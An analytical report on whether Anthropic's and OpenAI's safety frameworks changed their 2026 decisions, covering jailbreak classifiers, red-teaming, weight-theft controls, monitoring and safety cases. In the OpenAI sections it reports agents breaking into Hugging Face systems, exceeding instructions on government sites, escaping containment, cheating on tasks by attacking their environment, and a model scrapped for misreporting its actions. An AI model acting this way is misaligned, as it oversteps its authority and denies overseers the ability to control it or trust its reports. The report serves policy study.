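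That version refused an extra 0.38% of real users' requests and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. An average over all users also understates the effect on biologists. In an experiment Anthropic ran before activation, retraining a classifier on recent attacks cut their success rate from 11% to 0.53%. The retrained classifier also blocked 21.5% of the harmless questions in a graduate-level biology set, up from 17.9%.

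Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filter on the first question, only four answered all eight, and they took about 50 hours on average. The deployed filters were smaller and refused less, so they may have been weaker. They blocked 98.3% of a set of recorded attacks, compared with 93.1% for an earlier system, but this test cannot show how well the filters would block new methods.

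The RSP made Anthropic spend money on safeguards, but Anthropic also decided how much was enough, because it interpreted the rule itself. The RSP called for safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and rejected stricter readings that would bring "disproportionate costs". It expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

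The work also needed the departments that Karnofsky described, from production engineering to the staff who decide on exemptions. Anthropic offered outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak (one that works on most questions in a field). It also hired firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.

Much of the extra computation is no longer needed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first screens every conversation with a check that takes very little computation, since it reuses calculations the model has already made. This check passes about 5.5% of conversations to a full classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. This closes a gap in the older design, where an attacker could have the model write in riddles or code names that looked harmless without the request.

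In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests and needed 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of classifiers. The previous-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused only 0.073%, so the improvement in refusals is smaller than a comparison with the original 0.38% suggests. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. Keeping a filter that needs so little computing is weak evidence that a rule constrains Anthropic. The evidence is much better for 2025, when the published version increased the computing needed by nearly a quarter.

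OpenAI has built a similar system, in which a quick filter picks out conversations about biology and a second filter, which uses more compute, examines them. But OpenAI also has a biology threshold, so this does not show what a company would do without one. Frameworks may lead companies to build filters, or any large developer might eventually want them anyway. Anthropic noted in May 2025 that such filters were not yet the standard approach, so its policy may at least have led it to build them sooner.

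Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the ASL-3 measures did not address dangers outside the policy's weapons threshold, and that the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. One would expect this limited coverage if the threshold determined what engineers worked on, although engineers who were simply worried about the worst dangers might also have started with biology.

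### Limits on outgoing data

The case for crediting the RSP is weaker for security. Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls, many of which follow established practice at other security-conscious organisations. A growing company with valuable secrets would probably have adopted many of them anyway. One control requires employees who want access to model weights to use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval. Anthropic had already discussed this control in July 2023, two months before it published the RSP, so the policy may have sped up its adoption but did not inspire it.

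The most distinctive control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It works because the weights are very large files. To use invented numbers, suppose they take up one terabyte. At ten gigabits a second, a thief could copy them all in about 13 minutes. At ten megabits a second, the theft would take more than nine days, which gives the security team time to notice the unusual traffic and block it.

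Anthropic called these limits preliminary when it activated ASL-3. It expected to lower them over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights without being caught. Engineers could not set a limit until they understood what data was leaving and why, and this understanding also helped them detect and respond to other problems.

Staffing is easier to measure. Under the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic expected 5–10% of employees to work on security, and it reported 5.2%, including people in "security-adjacent roles". A figure just above the minimum could mean that the standard led Anthropic to spend more on security, or that the company counted enough adjacent jobs to reach 5%.

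The requirement was also still changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month as the activation. Under that version, the standard did not cover theft by employees who had access to the systems that process the weights. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably met this narrower standard even without the limits on outgoing data. If so, the company did more than its rule required, perhaps because some staff believed the rule was stricter than it was.

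Karnofsky considers the limits a reasonable bet but worries that the focus on weight theft came at the expense of ordinary security. By 2026 Anthropic had a Roadmap goal for ordinary security improvements, on the grounds that security depends on the weakest link and on getting "a large number of small things right". This fits his worry. The limits may have changed what engineers worked on but directed them to the wrong task, though the goal does not show that ASL-3 caused the neglect of ordinary security.

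### Why the next level produced so little work

A rule also required preparation for ASL-4, but Karnofsky saw that work stall. By his account, despite its severe penalty, the ASL-4 threshold produced much less work than the easier ASL-3 threshold. The main difference was whether engineers had something to build. For jailbreaks, they had a promising method by January 2025 and could measure its progress in hours of failed attacks. They had no comparable method for preventing theft by a state, and Anthropic had not specified the safeguards in detail. Williams and Freund explain that the 2026 revision turned some of these protections, including the second-highest of RAND's five security levels, into recommendations for the whole industry.

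### Results of the Frontier Safety Roadmap

The Roadmap is a test of goals without that penalty. Anthropic set its first goals on 19 February 2026. The outcomes below come from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) and the current Roadmap, which Anthropic last changed on 19 October.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three projects on extreme security | 1 April 2026 | Met; two projects had begun by 2 April |
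| Write a report on keeping customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
| Finish the first phase of a trial of extreme security | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Delayed, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Check systematically that models follow Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's description of how they should behave | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July, partly met, retired in October |
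| Find jailbreaks at least as well as bug bounty participants do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Propose how governments can support embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open; added in October |
| Investigate some cyberattacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development work | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Publish policy options on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Open; added in October |
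| Make a broad set of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open; expanded in October |

Anthropic has not listed any goal as missed, but it graded all of them itself, sometimes generously. In the extreme security trial, it did little on physical security, though the original goal had included it. It also tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It then retired the alignment goal, saying it needed time to consider which goals would be most effective, so one of the Roadmap's four main areas currently has no dated goal.

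The goal of red-teaming, or deliberately attacking, Anthropic's own filters has the clearest result. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with participants in the bug bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Both had to get answers to the same eight questions past three generations of classifiers. In the 24 resulting comparisons, the automated system beat the best human entry 23 times and tied once. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

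This is a much better test than a general statement that the work went well, because Anthropic already used questions and human entries like these to judge its filters. But the goal covered chemical and biological weapons, while the comparison covered only biological ones. Beating the best entry on each question also doesn't show that the system's answers were varied, and hundreds of people may find more kinds of weakness than one system does. Anthropic has promised a longer account, but until it appears, outsiders cannot tell how dangerous the winning answers were.

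It is also unclear how much the goal contributed. Anthropic was already using automated attacks to train its classifiers in January 2025, more than a year before it set the goal, and in February 2026 it already had "a technical path in mind". The goal may have added a deadline and a measure of success to work already under way. Anthropic has not said what the system cost, so there is no way to tell whether the company gave up much to build it.

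The extreme security projects are better evidence for modest goals. In May, Anthropic doubted that it could isolate its networks within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had also begun signing all text its models produce internally to show which model wrote it, and this had caught one harmless fault. According to Karnofsky, the old ASL-4 requirement had produced nothing so specific. However, Anthropic had more capable AI to help with the work in 2026, and it had not reached the level of protection that the old policy implied.

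Anthropic has found a limit to what the Roadmap can do. After the report on customers' data, it began a major project to change its practices but decided against a dated goal, because it thought "other internal processes" would provide enough pressure. That is a sensible reason not to add a deadline, but in giving it Anthropic admitted that important safety work at the company can go ahead without one.

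### The decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's policy did not require the company's most striking release decision in the first half of 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic decided to give access only to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

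In a footnote, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy's risk assessment covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk from all of these remained low. Anthropic was most worried about cyberattacks, which the assessment did not cover. A company following only the policy's requirements could have released the model to everyone.

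This is evidence against the policy's influence. The thresholds did not cover the danger that mattered most that spring. Anthropic also showed that it would accept a commercial cost for safety without a rule requiring it, which makes it more plausible that it would have built some of the ASL-3 safeguards without the policy. The policy may still have helped indirectly, by giving the company staff and habits suited to testing models before release, but the decision is not evidence that it did.

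Before giving its own staff wide access to the model on 24 February, Anthropic also held a 24-hour internal review to check that the model would not damage internal systems. This was the first such review, and Anthropic held it because early signs of the model's abilities were worrying. The review could have delayed the decision to widen access, so it may count as real deliberation.

Once Anthropic "publicly" deployed a significantly more capable model, its policy required it to publish a discussion of how the model changed its risk assessment. The policy did not define "publicly". *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post by an outside critic, argues that the company probably published this discussion late, because some partners had been using the model for several weeks before it appeared on 7 April. A separate 30-day deadline for some internal models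 began only when Anthropic decided that a model qualified, and the policy set no deadline for that decision. The critic thinks the delay itself mattered little, but that a company that cannot follow its own checklist may fail when more is at stake.

Version 3.1 of the policy states more clearly that Anthropic remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it. The company's November pause on general releases relied on a similar freedom. Eadicicco reported that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic no longer had a pause commitment, so it was relying on willingness.

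Between these two decisions, Anthropic found a way to sell a more capable successor to Mythos Preview by releasing it in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, does not have the relevant filters. Anthropic was therefore willing to restrict cyber work even though its policy had not listed cyberattacks among its main threats in April. But by then it had been running biology filters for about a year, which probably made the new ones easier to build.

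## What slowed OpenAI's models in 2026?

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 even though its policy did not require it to. OpenAI did have a rule about cyberattacks, and that summer it concluded that its next model, Astra, had crossed the rule's highest threshold. The company slowed training, delayed the model and spent heavily on monitoring. OpenAI's agents had also broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. Even a company with no safety framework might have slowed down after that, so OpenAI's response is not clear evidence that a threshold can change what a company does.

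The order of events helps to separate the two causes.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Hugging Face incident; OpenAI begins a two-week pause in some training |
| End of July | OpenAI reportedly divides its preparedness team's work among other teams |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that Astra may have Critical cyber capabilities and restricts work on it |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes its slowdown and new monitoring, with its largest planned training run on hold |
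| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rules that Astra is Critical, but that its safeguards are good enough for release |
| September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 25–26 September | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models again |
| 28 September | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra and proposes safety documents for training runs |

Most of these dates, and nearly all the reasons behind the decisions, come from OpenAI itself.

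### What the framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches High needs safeguards against misuse before release. One that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it, because an intruder, an employee or the model itself could do serious damage.

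A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. It can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the program's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets development resume once OpenAI has specified those measures, even if it has not yet put them in place. Another rule partly addresses this by requiring safeguards during development that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it sets no numerical limit on the risk. The Safety Advisory Group makes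 recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject.

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI was still only planning the update, although Astra might already have reached Critical.

### The first pause began before the finding about Astra

OpenAI has explained its two-week pause in two ways. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra as reasons for the slowdown. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* (2026) linked the pause only to the incident.

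The dates fit the later explanation better. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for the Associated Press that the first halt came in July. The evidence about Astra came from tests in early August. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. So the pause began before OpenAI had the result that would trigger its rule. Astra also had no part in the Hugging Face incident.

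The framework did not call for this pause. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, the framework requires it to check the evidence and review the safeguards, but allows it to keep training in the meantime. Heath's TIME article, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), likewise presented the slowdown as a response to the incident.

Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. If so, the company already had good enough safeguards in July but was not applying them to all its research. A framework that focuses on release for every model below Critical makes such gaps more likely.

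### What the finding about Astra added

On 7 August OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. OpenAI said these steps applied its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported that the framework required the slowdown, but OpenAI had given Axios the story, so the report does not independently confirm the reason. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

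OpenAI continued some Astra training under the new controls but held a significant number of other jobs until it could move them to more secure systems. Continuing the training may still have complied with the framework, since OpenAI had listed the controls it wanted and had not yet made a final finding. Outsiders cannot check this because the framework did not describe a Critical standard in advance.

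The new monitoring rules help separate the threshold's effect from the incident's. One rule covers all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had rated that model High, so the incident, not a Critical finding about Astra, explains why the company began to monitor it more closely. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted the company had not been monitoring the model involved in the incident because it had underestimated what the model could do.

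Another rule extends the monitoring to any other work in which Astra uses tools. The Critical threshold is the best explanation for this extra coverage, because the rule applies only to Astra and OpenAI introduced it after deciding that the model might be Critical.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. Constantin describes this as a fifth of the machine, which is too high unless OpenAI monitors everything. If OpenAI monitored half of the computing it uses to run models, monitoring would add 10% to the total. The extra computing needed may also fall, as it did for Anthropic's weapons classifiers.

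When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This small if-then commitment puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

The largest training run was on hold for more than two weeks. OpenAI first wanted to see how models behaved in smaller runs and to get more evidence that they were aligned. On 28 August it restarted a large run meant for future versions of Astra, after setting stricter requirements for the training environment. Both the incident and the finding were reasons to wait, and OpenAI's public explanations do not separate them.

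### Astra's final rating and release

By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to rate Astra as Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. It might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 newer ones. Astra did much better on that test than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

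This result was much clearer than Anthropic's for biology. A tester can run an attack on a real browser and see whether it works, whereas Anthropic had to rely on harmless stand-ins for dangerous laboratory work. OpenAI still had to decide whether the evidence amounted to "many" critical systems, and it chose the answer that was worse for its business.

The framework allowed a release only if the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judged that they did. On a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and account checks had to catch the other 8.5%. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, the models could cheat on very hard tasks by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

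OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities at first, then expand access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) added that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI therefore accepted some commercial cost to release the model this way.

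OpenAI judged the safeguards adequate 25 days after its first announcement about Astra. That is very little time to build and test protections for the highest danger level in a framework. OpenAI could probably move that fast because it had already started strengthening its research systems after the July incident.

Karnofsky worried that companies would hesitate to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so would force them into a long pause. OpenAI did declare a crossing, but its rule was easier to follow than Anthropic's old one because OpenAI decided for itself what the Critical standard was and whether it had met it. This freedom probably made it easier for OpenAI to report the crossing honestly. It also makes the episode weak evidence of whether OpenAI would obey a rule that delayed the release of a finished model by a year.

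### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI also reorganised the staff who assess catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face incident. According to that report, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. The report said OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

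OpenAI denied the main claim in the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. The newspaper and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for the different dangers, and disagree mainly about whether a preparedness team still exists.

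The change would not obviously break the framework, which has the Safety Advisory Group review evidence. OpenAI still reached its finding about Astra roughly a week later. Constantin worries that no single team now sees the whole picture. This could matter for a model whose danger comes from being both good at hacking and inclined to exceed its instructions.

### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

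On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions that summer while using US government websites. Within hours, it paused training of its latest models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) noted that OpenAI's incident report links the pause to a separate containment failure on 20 September, though Condon's report might suggest that the disclosure led to it.

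OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as new problems appeared. It had already found Astra to be Critical, so the framework required adequate safeguards during the development of any model at that level. But OpenAI stopped when it did because of an incident. No government made it stop, and President Trump had just told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, of 23 October, included a section on resuming frontier training.

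OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra three days after the pause began. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It would have appeared in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in October, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). Jain gave a more specific reason, that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

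None of the framework's High or Critical thresholds concerns either behaviour. The framework could still have mattered indirectly, because OpenAI would have to show that a misaligned version of a model as good at hacking as Astra could not cause severe harm, and more deception would make this harder to show. But the main rules set no pass mark for honesty and do not require each model to be at least as well aligned as the last. "The bar" may instead be a standard from August, when OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. If so, it was more a response to that summer's events than a product of the 2025 framework.

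Most of the press coverage repeats one Wall Street Journal story that relied on Jain for the reasons, so it is less independent than the number of articles suggests. The News International adds that researchers raised the concerns, which is weak evidence of deliberation without knowing who disagreed with them. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. With these models already on sale, the company lost less by cancelling another.

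*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for dropping the model, a decision it seems to have made on its own, but argues that a private company should not be responsible for that decision. This is the clearest example of leaders' judgment being the cause. They may have judged well, but they could have decided the opposite without crossing any published threshold.

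### Written safety arguments for training runs

On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use, an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in other industries, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

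卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, summarised the full proposal for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The documentary duties work in steps:

1. The training team writes a safety case for its run.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk.
3. The training team replies to the dissent.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
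5. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company follows a plan, which it must have ready, for pausing every affected run.

The senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case, and this responsibility counts in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims. After a serious misalignment incident, the company must keep its staff informed during the investigation, then publish the findings and the changes it makes. It must also warn any affected outsiders as soon as possible. OpenAI was already implementing these recommendations internally and expected to revise them in the following weeks.

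The dissent report is the most promising part. Someone must object in writing before the decision, and the people who want to continue must answer. The veto also matters, because the head of safety could stop a run even if everyone else wanted to continue, whereas under the 2025 framework the company's leaders could overrule the Safety Advisory Group. How much difference these measures make will depend on whether the person writing the dissent can choose what to examine, and on what happens to the career of someone who uses the veto.

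In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) doubts that the method can work yet, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on ad hoc judgments under heavy pressure to let development continue, so safety cases would probably become a rubber stamp. Westover also thinks checks on deployment come too late, like a plan to brake only when the car gets near a cliff.

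OpenAI's proposal partly addresses the objection about timing, because it applies before training continues as well as before release. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* similarly covered research, internal use and public release as separate stages. The objection about approval is harder to answer, because OpenAI's own executives hold the vetoes. They have more reason to approve a weak case than the outside auditors who could halt development in the scheme Westover was criticising.

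### Threshold, incident or both?

One way to compare the explanations is to ask what OpenAI would have done if only one of the two causes had been present.

| Explanation | Critical finding, but no incident | Incident, but no Critical finding |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold worked | OpenAI slows down | OpenAI carries on |
| The incident did the work, and the framework supplied the vocabulary | OpenAI carries on | OpenAI slows down |
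| Both were needed | OpenAI carries on | OpenAI carries on |

The two-week pause in July comes close to showing the effect of the incident alone, because OpenAI had no Critical finding yet and the incident was enough to slow it down. The late September pause also followed an incident, but OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical, so the rating may have contributed too.

There is no equally good test of a Critical finding alone. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and more testing, apparently without an incident prompting it. This suggests that its thresholds can make the company prepare, although the High threshold did not require it to stop development. But Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview without a cyber threshold, so OpenAI's leaders might have restricted Astra without one too.

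The threshold most plausibly explains the decisions of 7 August, because they came within a day of the finding and OpenAI cited the framework when it made them. The pause and the extra monitoring applied only to Astra, but the stricter security controls also covered other highly capable models. The incident explains the first pause and the closer monitoring of weaker models. It probably also made the August rules much easier to impose, since nobody at OpenAI could still argue that the danger was hypothetical. On this reading, the scale and speed of the work on Astra required both the threshold and the incident, but the initial decision to slow down did not.

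OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", which gives some support to the idea that the framework only supplied vocabulary. But a shared vocabulary can affect decisions. Once OpenAI had publicly called Astra potentially Critical, an engineer who wanted to exempt an experiment from the new controls would have had to explain why the label did not apply.

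Several kinds of internal record would help to settle the matter:

- **Drafts of the Critical security standard.** If engineers were writing them before July, the threshold had forced some preparation. If the earliest draft came after the incident, it probably had not.
- **Requests for more monitoring.** If the Safety Advisory Group asked for it before July and leaders refused, the framework had identified the problem but lacked the force to fix it.
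- **Astra's release schedule.** A change on 7 August would point to the finding, and one in July to the incident.
- **The pass marks for GPT-6.1 Astra's two failed evaluations.** If staff set them before they saw the results, OpenAI followed a rule it had not published. If not, leaders made a judgment about this particular model.

Some of these records should exist, because the framework requires OpenAI to document its reports to the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and the reasons for them. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, with limits for very sensitive material. The public has no such right, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for releasing a major model. That promise does not clearly cover the decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model never reached the public.

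## Revisions and disputed releases: learning or loosening?

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, eleven days after it first reported that Astra might have crossed the framework's highest cyber threshold. A company that changes its rules at such a moment may have learned that they were wrong, or it may want to avoid following them. These motives are hard to tell apart because a company that wants to avoid a rule will usually argue that the rule was wrong.

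The timing of a change can help distinguish learning from loosening. A company gains little by dropping a rule years before it applies, and critics have time to object. If the company drops the rule a few weeks before it would have to comply, self-interest is a more likely explanation. Published reasons also help, because outsiders can check whether they support the change.

| Change | Main effect | Did the old rule already apply? | Did the company give reasons? |
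|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic allows six months between full rounds of tests, up from three (October 2024) | Corrects an error | Yes; Anthropic had just missed a deadline by three days | Yes |
| Anthropic drops its promise to define each safety level one step ahead (March 2025) | Removes a duty | Almost; ASL-3 was about seven weeks away | Yes |
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk (April 2025) | Removes a duty | No | Yes |
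| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its ASL-3 security standard (May 2025) | Removes a duty | Almost; ASL-3 was eight days away | Yes |
| Anthropic drops the pause commitment (February 2026) | Removes a duty | No | Yes, at length |
| Anthropic stops listing cyberattacks (February 2026) | Removes scrutiny | Yes | No |
| Anthropic introduces Risk Reports (February 2026) | Adds scrutiny | There was no equivalent rule | Yes |
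| Anthropic redefines its AI research threshold (February to July 2026) | Partly corrects an error, partly removes a duty | Almost | Yes |
| OpenAI starts to rewrite its framework (August 2026) | Adds scrutiny | Yes | Yes |

### Anthropic's revisions up to May 2025

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and reported four ways it had fallen short of the policy's exact wording. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Version 2.0 of the policy, released at the same time, lengthened the interval between tests because the shorter one had forced staff to rush. Rushed tests are a real problem and three days is a trivial breach, even if relaxing a rule just after breaking it looks bad.

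The same revision removed a safety margin. Under version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) tested a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. It aimed to design tests that would trigger a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from real danger. A model that narrowly avoided a warning would have at most two-thirds of the dangerous amount at the next test.

A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish this margin, and that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. It replaced the number with informal estimates and kept the fourfold interval between tests. The change corrected an overly precise forecast, but it also removed Anthropic's main numerical reason for believing that a model could not go from safe to dangerous between two tests.

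The next two changes came much closer to the moment when the old rules would have applied. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. It withdrew this promise on 31 March 2025, explaining that thresholds for different dangers do not fall into neat levels, and said it would instead review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In the same version, it partly kept the promise by describing a weapons ability that it expected to require ASL-4. But it left the ASL-4 safeguards, which engineers would have needed in order to prepare, for a later update.

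On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. It now also excluded any employee who had access, or could request access, to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also said that few employees could steal the weights.

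The argument has a gap, because a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic activated ASL-3 eight days later. It may have had good reasons for leaving these employees out, but it could have stated those reasons in 2024, when it last rewrote the standard.

### The pause commitment and competitors

Soon after publishing the first RSP, Anthropic told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that the pause commitment was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. The commitment still had specific consequences in 2025. If Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 safeguards or an adequate substitute in place, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security was ready.

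Version 3.0 ended the commitment in February 2026, before any model had triggered a pause. Anthropic's main reason, repeated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Announcing the change early was better than waiting for a crisis. But the change still mainly removed a burdensome duty, because Anthropic had already addressed the problem of careless competitors in its 2023 policy. It wrote in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one, citing the danger of a race to the bottom. By October 2024 it had reversed this position in its broader escape clause, on the grounds that its own models would add little to the danger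 from a careless competitor.

The current policy has three commitments about competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can.
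- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay in a close race against a careless competitor, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the list does not cover.

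Anthropic used this freedom when it delayed its latest model in November 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The delay ends on a set date unless the company decides it needs longer, whereas a pause under the 2023 rule would have ended when Anthropic had the required safeguards in place.

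It is also narrower, since the old commitment covered training as well as release. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wants it to slow down.

Other companies had made similar exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind wrote the same year that its adoption of its framework's protocols might depend on other developers adopting similar ones. OpenAI's version is the easiest to check because the company has to announce when it uses the exception.

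### Security against states

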